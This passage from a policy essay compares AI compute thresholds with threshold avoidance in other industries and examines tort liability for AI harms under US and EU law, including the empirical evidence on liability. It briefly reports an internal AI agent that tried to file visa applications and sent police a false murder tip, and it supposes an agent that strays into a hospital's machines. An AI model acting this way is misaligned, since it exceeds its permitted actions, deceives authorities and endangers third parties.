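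In a simplified version of the rule, cars under 1,500 kg must travel 15 km on a litre of fuel and heavier ones only 13 km. A 1,490 kg car that manages 14 km would fail, and its maker could either redesign the engine or add 10 kg and pass. The extra weight would slightly increase fuel use, which the rule is meant to reduce, and Ito and Sallee note in their 2014 draft that it also increases the harm to others in accidents.

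The carmakers changed the product because weight was easier to change than fuel economy. They weren't exploiting weak checks, as the French employers did, since anyone can weigh a car. AI developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way, even if training compute were counted perfectly. A developer might, for example, put its effort into distilling a small model instead of training a large one. If someone stole or published the small model's weights, more people could run it on their own machines than could run a large model, so the rule could make a dangerous capability harder to contain.

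Japan's steps also complicate the theoretical case for replacing one big jump in duties with several small ones. Each small step gives carmakers less reason to respond, but having several steps puts many more cars close to a threshold.

### Pacific halibut seasons

Halibut managers set a yearly catch limit and closed the fishery once boats had reached it. The American fleet reached it sooner and sooner because of more vessels and better efficiency, according to a report by the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC, 1993). The United States didn't limit the number of boats, and 4,270 of them landed halibut in 1990, when most areas were open for only a few days a year.

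Shorter seasons gave each crew more reason to catch fish quickly. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, managers tried stricter rules, which only made the race to catch fish worse. In the last years of the system, Alaskan crews landed their whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days.

Canada limited the number of halibut boats to 435 in 1979, but crews still raced to catch the fish. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a member of the halibut commission told the Canadian parliament that the season had shrunk from 60 days to six within about ten years. If the total catch stayed the same, the fleet was catching fish ten times as fast. Crews who waited for better weather could lose much of their year's income. The witness recalled a storm in about 1987 in which nine boats and three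 lives were lost.

Both countries eventually gave each quota holder a share of the catch, and Alaska did so in 1995. IPHC's *1995 Annual Report* (1995) associates the Alaskan programme's first year with longer seasons, less waste, better prices and an end to the chaotic openings. By 2006 the season lasted more than eight months. This is a before-and-after account of one fishery, and other things also changed. For instance, the combined catch in 1995 was the lowest in 11 years, which could have raised prices by itself.

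The reform kept a limit on total catch but gave each quota holder a share that nobody else could take, so holders no longer lost fish to competitors by waiting.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a limit on AI releases, because the old system controlled when people could act. A national limit of, say, ten frontier releases a year, first come, first served, would recreate the race. Companies would have to launch before their rivals used up the places, and extra testing could set them back a year. A separate yearly allowance for each developer avoids that problem. A developer that spent two more weeks on testing would delay its launch, and perhaps later ones too, but no rival could take its place.

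A yearly allowance of releases would be weaker than a fishing quota in another way. A halibut quota limits the weight of fish caught, which inspectors can measure and which matters for the stock. An allowance of releases wouldn't limit how capable the models are. Developers could also keep training and using models between releases, whereas crews can't catch halibut while the season is closed.

### What made avoidance large or small

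A threshold distorts firm sizes less when its duties cost less, as the cost-jump model predicts. France has another threshold at 10 employees, where firms start paying social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly and owe a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues estimate that these duties add close to zero to the cost per worker, and that their fixed cost is insignificant in most industries. The distribution of firm sizes shows some break at 10, but a much smaller one than at 50.

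Firms don't always comply when the cost is low, though. The estimated jump in costs at 50 employees was only about 0.4% of payroll, yet many firms avoided it because writing a smaller number on a tax form cost them almost nothing. In Japan, adding weight to a car was presumably cheaper than meeting the stricter fuel target. Firms' responses in both countries depended on how the cost of complying compared with the cost of the cheapest way to avoid it.

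How firms avoid a rule depends on what the regulator measures. Some American companies pushed down their share price for a few months, while French employers could misstate their headcount without changing how many people they employed. A share price averaged over a year would be harder to push down, and a headcount taken from payroll records would be harder to falsify. Neither remedy would have worked in Japan, because carmakers there actually made their cars heavier.

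Where enforcement is weak, firms can grow past a threshold while staying below it on paper, because nobody checks their reported size. But they have little reason to limit their growth or underreport their size if the duty above the threshold isn't enforced. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal, India and Sri Lanka that found slower growth just below size thresholds but relatively little effect on the overall size distribution of firms. They suggest uneven enforcement, overlapping rules and poor data as possible reasons.

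### How far this applies to frontier AI

These methods need many more cases than frontier AI can provide. Epoch AI's figures for May 2026 include about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. An even spread on a logarithmic scale would place only about 0.7 of a model between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26. Even if no developer were avoiding the threshold, the chance of finding at least one model in that range would be about 50%, and the chance of finding two or more about 15%. The models also come from a small number of companies, so the decisions behind them aren't independent.

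The data on AI models' compute are also too rough to show a similar spike. Garicano and colleagues calculate that the French spike would be almost impossible to see if headcounts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of compute are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A reporting duty probably costs too little, compared with a frontier training run, to make a developer give up much capability. But a duty costing $1 million would add about 1% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at Jack Clark's 2024 prices, a larger share than the French firms' 0.4% of payroll. A developer might well choose a favourable way of counting compute if doing so cost nothing.

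The French case is the best guide to that risk. Companies calculate their own compute, as French firms do their headcount, under a complicated definition and with few outside checks. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the authorities monitor firm size using reliable records they already have. An AI regulator could compare a developer's declared compute with its cloud bills or the hours its chips ran.

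The evidence is less informative about caps. French and American companies could lawfully cross their thresholds by accepting the duties, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if growth itself had been illegal. Halibut crews did face a prohibition, and they put their effort into the few days when fishing was allowed.

Enforcement is easier with so few developers. France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. A regulator overseeing a dozen AI companies could assign several people to each and ask for the original plans of any model that ended up just below the threshold.

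## How liability for harm would work instead

Under outcome-based liability, a court examines a model only after someone has suffered harm, so lawmakers don't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. This liability is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation.

Suppose a small company trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the American one. It sells the model as an agent that searches customers' computer systems for weaknesses. One customer shares a network with a hospital. The agent strays into the hospital's machines and stops a drug pump. A patient suffers a lasting injury and sues the company.

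### One accident under three rules

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the injury. California applies a general rule of this kind, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis. Economists usually judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected cost of the harm it would prevent. If a list confining the agent to the customer's own machines would have cost $50,000 and removed a 2% chance of a $5 million injury, it would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out was careless. But the developer holds most of the evidence about how it designed and tested the agent.

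Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took precautions. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner whose animal hurts someone. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that the rule covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies because developers can't fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. Both argue for applying strict liability to frontier or advanced AI, so a judge might treat a small company's security agent as an ordinary product.

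Product liability depends on the product's condition rather than the developer's conduct. The patient has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, a claimant would often show a defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design, such as the same agent with the list of permitted machines. The text on congress.wiki waives the need for an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It also lets a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else.

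| Rule | What the patient must prove | What the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused the injury | It took the precautions a careful developer would take |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity that caused the injury | Running such an agent is an ordinary activity |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | The agent is a service, or was as safe as people could expect |

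Strict liability also affects how many models a developer releases. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can release ten models as freely as one. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it has a reason to delay or cancel a release whose remaining risk outweighs the profit, even without a legal limit on the number of releases.

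### Why the model's size doesn't matter

The patient's lawyers would not need to know how much compute the developer used to train the agent. The developer would also gain nothing by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a 10^26 threshold, because a slightly larger model would only slightly increase its expected liability and would not trigger a set of new duties.

A law limited to frontier models could miss trouble caused by smaller ones. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents, which the company called "non-frontier", tried to fill out American visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Liability could cover that agent, but the applications were never complete enough to process and a filter marked the tip as spam, so there was little harm to compensate.

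Liability therefore depends on harm rather than model size. Under California's SB 53, a developer's duty to report an incident also depends on harm, but a tort claim can start from a single injury or a modest loss.

### When liability works better than regulation

The usual framework for choosing between liability and safety regulation comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). The choice depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they do, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

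Take a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

If a $30 million precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm, taking it would leave society $70 million better off. Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

| Developer's position | Liability it expects | Buys the precaution? |
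|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk, can pay in full and is sure to lose in court | $100 million | Yes |
| Thinks the chance of harm is 0.1% | $10 million | No |
| Expects victims to recover in one case out of five | $20 million | No |
| Has only $1 billion in assets | $10 million | No |

One argument for liability is that developers usually know much more than officials about how they trained a model and how it did in tests. A developer facing the full cost of any harm can look for the cheapest precaution, while a regulator may waste money by ordering the wrong one. Developers' advantage in knowledge is smaller for risks that nobody understands well. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to reporting that Porcaro cites. Governments may also know more than developers about some dangers, such as what hostile states are trying to do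 with stolen models.

Many victims won't sue, either because they don't know that an AI system was involved or because they decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. If only one victim in five recovers damages, courts could restore developers' incentive to prevent harm by awarding five times the harm, but they would need a good estimate of how many cases never reach them.

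Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation for thousands of small developers, because regulators have to inspect companies that will never hurt anyone, while courts spend money only after an accident. Regulation may be cheaper for the perhaps a dozen companies at the frontier. Inspecting them would cost little compared with a training run, and a lawsuit over what happened inside one of their models could need years of expert evidence.

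The strongest argument against relying on liability for catastrophes is that the company responsible may be unable to pay. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. For frontier AI, this suggests leaving ordinary injuries mainly to the courts and adding regulation for disasters that no company could pay for.

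### Companies that can't pay

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If p is the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay

p × (the smaller of H and A)

A firm with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm expects to lose $10 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. A $30 million precaution that removed the risk would cost three times what the firm expects to save, so the firm will not buy it. A firm would need more than $3 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

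When a firm's assets wouldn't cover the harm from an accident, liability gives it some reason to prevent the accident but often no reason to limit the damage. Suppose the firm could spend $4 million to halve the chance of the accident. Its expected liability would fall by $5 million, so it would go ahead. Now suppose it could spend $5 million to reduce the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion. The expected harm to other people would fall by $80 million, but the firm would save nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

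The assets available to pay claims can shrink quickly, as they did at Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or celebrity-like characters. The company was valued at $1 billion within little more than a year of launch. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and to possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, so liability was only part of the trouble. The company had already agreed to settle five cases, but anyone with a remaining claim must now share what is left with its other creditors.

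Large companies could also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. A laboratory could put its riskiest project in a subsidiary with only $50 million in assets, so that victims could normally recover damages only from the subsidiary. Courts sometimes hold the owner liable anyway, but usually only when it has abused the arrangement. A rule making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries would help, much as California's rule does by counting affiliates' revenue with the developer's own.

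Even the richest developers couldn't pay for the worst cases. If a court valued each life at $10 million, 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion. A court also can't collect damages after human extinction or the collapse of a government.

### Weil's replies

Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary liability falls short here, arguing in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that they were taking it.

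Suppose a way of deploying agents has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million, but no court could ever collect it. To make the developer face that cost through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add

$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

to the compensation in each one. The developer would then expect to pay $101 million in all, and it would take any precaution that cost less and removed both risks.

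Courts would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a hundred or more. The method also relies on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the punitive award would have to be $10 billion, which would bankrupt many developers and bring back the judgment-proof problem.

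American law would also have to change. The Supreme Court has held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is a hundred times. According to Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law also requires provable negligence. Most critics, according to the summary, doubt either that the catastrophic risk is real or that the plan is politically feasible, but don't dispute the plan's merits if the risk is real.

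A developer might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a filter that cut the small accidents from 10% to 1% would save it about $91 million in expected payments, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil concedes this, and would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That condition removes much of the reward for a filter that stops only the small accidents, but the developer would still pay nothing for catastrophic risks that have no related smaller accident.

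Weil's other main reply is compulsory insurance. If the developer with $1 billion in assets had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million. An insurer that could check whether the developer had taken the $30 million precaution would charge much less if it had, so the developer would take the precaution to save on insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version in which the required cover rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

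Insurers have long records of house fires and car crashes but almost none of AI disasters, so they would partly be guessing when they set premiums. One fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, which makes the risk hard to spread. No private insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. Scaling the cover to a model's dangerous capabilities would also require somebody to measure them and choose the levels, as with a capability threshold.

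Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments write proper regulations. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. That is a good reason to let victims sue but a weaker one for making liability the centrepiece, because Weil's version needs new rules on fault, punitive damages and insurance. Some of these would have to come from legislatures, which could pass safety rules instead.

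### Proving that the model caused the harm

All three kinds of claim require proof of causation. In the hospital case, logs might show that the agent sent the command that stopped the pump. Causation is much harder to prove when a person misuses a model, since the attacker might have succeeded without the model.

Suppose a criminal's chance of breaking into a bank is 40% without an AI model and 60% with one. Among successful attacks by criminals who used the model, the share that happened because of it is

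(60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a model increases successful attacks on banks by half, there is a one-third chance that it caused any particular successful attack. That fails the test, so the developer would pay nothing for any of the attacks. A bank could win on these figures alone only if the model more than doubled the criminal's chances of success. Courts could instead award each bank a third of its losses, but that is an exception to the normal rule.

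Misuse also raises the question of whether the criminal's choice should relieve the developer of responsibility. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be liable for third parties' misuse of their tools. Under European product law, by contrast, a manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation if a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage.

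A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would bar developers from arguing in their defence that an AI model "acted on its own".

### Open weights and contracts

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor it, correct its faults or take it back. The user may keep no logs, and other people may have altered the model several times. Someone injured by the model could struggle to prove which version was involved, let alone which developer introduced the fault.

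The Future of Life Institute's separate strict liability bill would make a frontier developer pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from published weights, including altered versions, for five years after release. Developers in the chain would share the cost according to their contribution, but a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. This would give developers a strong reason to test a model before publishing it, but also a reason not to publish. Kahn lists damage to open-source AI among the main drawbacks of strict liability. Both incentives would be weak for a hobbyist with no assets.

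Foreign developers are harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act would require them to name an American agent to receive legal papers before they could offer a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that didn't comply. A court could still do little about copies of a model already circulating.

Contracts can move the cost of an accident to a company that can't prevent it. Under JPMorgan's terms, for example, clients bear the losses caused by their AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A contract can't take away the hospital patient's claim, because the patient never signed it. But the developer could have required its customer to reimburse it for any damages. The patient would receive the same compensation, but the developer would have much less reason to add the list of permitted machines.

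Such promises aren't always harmful. A customer that deploys an agent recklessly may be the right party to pay, and a large customer can demand a lower price for taking on the risk. The Future of Life Institute would still void business contracts that offload a frontier developer's liability onto others. It is mainly concerned about small companies, which have little power to negotiate.

### European law

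The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date by one day. A company could still launch a product just before the date to stay under the old rules, but it could do so only once.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

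The hospital patient would have a good claim, because the directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to private property and personal data. The hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of its own equipment, since only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used only for work. Somebody whose AI agent made a bad investment couldn't use it either, as ActuIA points out.

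A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a lot for models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. But scientific advances made while the developer still controls the product also count, so a company that runs its own chatbot has to keep up with new research.

The directive deals with several of the difficulties above. A contract can't limit what a developer owes an injured person. The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but giving a model away doesn't by itself exempt a company. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without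 public money.

The directive would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim compensation, and OpenAI could argue that it had not yet placed the models on the market or put them into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

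The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and help European companies compete. Socialist and Green MEPs want it back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, says the AI Act is enough. However, the AI Act imposes duties and fines and does not provide compensation for victims.

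### American law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mostly rely on state tort law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls lawsuits under existing laws one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term.

In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, which was significant because AI companies usually call their chatbots services. The case settled in 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports a newer suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents. That suit could test how the law treats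 autonomous systems, a question Anthropic describes as open.

California's frontier laws have added little for victims. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the state's Attorney General sue developers that broke its safety duties. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for later ones. A model that cost less to train would have carried a smaller maximum penalty, however much damage it did.

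SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can collect them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An earlier version set the limit at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The penalties are for failing to file a report or follow a safety framework, not for causing harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says legislators traded away liability provisions after industry lobbying.

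Several proposals would go further. The AI LEAD Act would create federal claims including defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

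New Jersey's A5607 comes closest to strict liability, but only for chatbots. A provider would have to ensure that its chatbot didn't injure users, and could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill was in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The duty is to users, so it wouldn't obviously help the hospital patient, who never used the agent.

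Federal legislation could also take rights away. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft combines a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with limits on some state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) finds that the exceptions in Blackburn's draft may leave considerable room for state consumer protection law. The wording of such exceptions could matter more to victims than the new duty, because state courts are where most of them can sue now.

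### How liability brings back lines

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. The version of California's SB 813 that senators considered in April 2025 would have given civil immunity for harm from any AI system certified by a private body that the Attorney General had designated, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysis. NBC News reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits if they met disclosure requirements.

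Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sets out the case for such exchanges. Companies may hide problems if their records could be used against them in court, and immunity lets them be open with auditors. The drawback is that the standard becomes a new threshold. Suppose a developer faces $100 million of expected liability and can remove it with a $5 million certificate. If the certifier doesn't require the $30 million precaution from the earlier example, the developer has no further reason to pay for it. It would do better to choose the most lenient certifier, as French employers chose the headcount that suited them.

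A certificate that merely counted as evidence of reasonable care would preserve more of the incentive. Victims could still win by showing that the developer knew of a danger the certifier had missed. But the certificate would give companies less certainty, so fewer would probably apply.

Some liability proposals also use size to decide which developers to protect or burden. The liability shield in the Illinois bill mentioned earlier covers only developers of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability only to frontier developers and exempt universities and companies that build on their models. That protects small firms, but it requires a definition of "frontier", which raises the same difficulties as the compute laws.

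The EU directive also has a rule for small firms. If a large manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't recover damages from the small company. The victim loses nothing, because the agreement affects only how the two companies divide the damages. The EU's definition of a small enterprise requires fewer than 50 employees, the same threshold that French firms avoided on their tax forms.

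## What studies of liability show

In 1973 the company Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two of its former employees owned and ran. Allied sold the firm raw materials and bought back the pesticide. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, fumes sometimes halted traffic nearby, and both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth only $32 by then and never paid. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, use the case to show how a large company can pass a dangerous job to one that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Researchers have studied how common this is and whether liability reduces harm despite it.

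### Small firms in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked across the whole American economy for signs that companies were avoiding liability for hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which make people ill many years after exposure. The delay gives a company time to close down before anyone sues. The study compares how many small firms entered different industries between 1967 and 1980, a period that spans a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. The number of small firms grew faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict. Ringleb and Wiggins suggest that large companies were spinning off risky work to protect their assets.

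The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study doesn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were independent. An independent newcomer may simply have seen a business opportunity. But companies have sometimes stated their motive openly. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the tobacco company Philip Morris, which said it had created a holding company to insulate each of its businesses from the others' liabilities.

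Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that stricter liability can also attract small firms when every firm is able to pay in full. In one example, an accident at a firm producing y units costs it b + βy², where b and β are constants. The most efficient size for a firm is then

y = √(b/β)

If a change in the law quadruples β, making accidents at large firms much more expensive, the efficient firm size halves. Even if higher prices cut the industry's total sales by a tenth, the number of firms rises by 80% (0.9/0.5 = 1.8), and each firm takes more care than before. We therefore can't tell from the number of small firms whether an industry is dodging liability or has become safer.

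Later research found that companies facing new liability risks grew rather than shrank. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied 2,209 firms whose workers were already handling a chemical when scientists identified it as a carcinogen. Within a few years these firms were about 10% larger than similar firms without the exposure, and those close to bankruptcy grew by 38–48% more than their peers. Many bought large, unrelated businesses with plenty of cash, which would leave more money for future victims. Managers may have done this to save their own jobs. Firms where shareholders had more control didn't grow and instead paid out more cash to shareholders, which put it beyond victims' reach.

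These firms faced claims for past exposure, and selling a factory wouldn't have removed those claims. The study therefore provides little evidence about where a company would put its next dangerous project, which is the choice that matters most for AI.

The oil industry's response to the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 is further evidence that companies do not simply evade liability. *Liability and organizational choice* finds that the industry contracted out less after the spill increased its liability, although Hansmann and Kraakman report that Shell announced it would hire independent contractors to carry its crude oil. The paper's explanation is that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, and the company that hired it bears some of the cost of the extra accidents.

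### Toxic spills under strict liability

Measuring the harm itself is a better test. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst toxic sites, and most states passed similar laws for the rest. Some states chose strict liability, while others required proof of negligence. The number with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. Alberini and Austin used these differences to study spills companies reported to the EPA over those nine years.

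States that adopted strict liability had more spills than similar states, and continued to after adopting it. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only when Alberini and Austin modelled each state's choice of law, so the finding depends on how good that model is. The data are also state totals, with no record of what individual firms spent on safety.

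The 1999 version of the study found signs that companies were passing risky work to smaller firms, and called the tendency widespread. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), is more cautious. It finds that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases, and that small firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Risky work may have moved to existing small firms, a shift that a study of new entrants, such as Ringleb and Wiggins's, would miss.

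### When parent companies gained protection

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a case in which liability became weaker. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. The decision changed little in regions where courts already applied a narrow rule, so the study used plants there as the comparison group.

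Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. Their output and employment didn't measurably change. They did less to prevent pollution, with 15–17% fewer improvements to equipment and production processes. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up.

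This is the most convincing evidence that a liability shield makes companies less careful, because it compares plants with the same parent company and plants that use the same chemicals. It is also the closest match to a laboratory that puts its riskiest project in a thinly funded subsidiary. But it concerns routine pollution, and a 5–9% rise in such pollution is weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

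### Texas oil producers and the bond

Regulators can also make companies show in advance that money will be available. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee against environmental costs. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare firms that had posted a bond with similar firms that hadn't yet.

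Many small producers left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left in each year, counting from March to February:

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
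| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Four-fifths of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $1 million. These producers' output fell by about 5% as they became bonded, and larger firms took over most of the lost production. The firms with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

Environmental damage also fell. Unplugged wells can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Departing firms abandoned about 16 of them a month before the bond and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas during drilling) fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

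The evidence is stronger for the departures than for the environmental improvements. Boomhower could measure blowouts only statewide, so nobody can tell whether small firms caused the fall. The before-and-after comparison for blowouts and violations also starts in June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have prepared early, or something else may have changed. Other Texas rules changed at the time, but they were mostly procedural and so are an unlikely cause.

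The bond had these effects even though it covered only a fraction of the cost of a clean-up. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* puts the bond at about $2,500 a well and the cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $40,000. The bond probably worked mainly by screening firms. Insurers charged according to a driller's finances and safety record, so a careless firm with little money had to pay more or leave the industry.

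Companies can still pass wells to firms that may never plug them. Suppose plugging a well will cost $100,000, and a small buyer has a 60% chance of going bankrupt first. Selling the well cuts the owner's expected cost to $40,000, and the buyer and seller can split the $60,000 saved. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), low-value wells went disproportionately to low-value firms. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Some buyers may have planned to restart them, since small firms often have lower running costs, but the pattern is consistent with companies selling wells to avoid the cost of plugging them.

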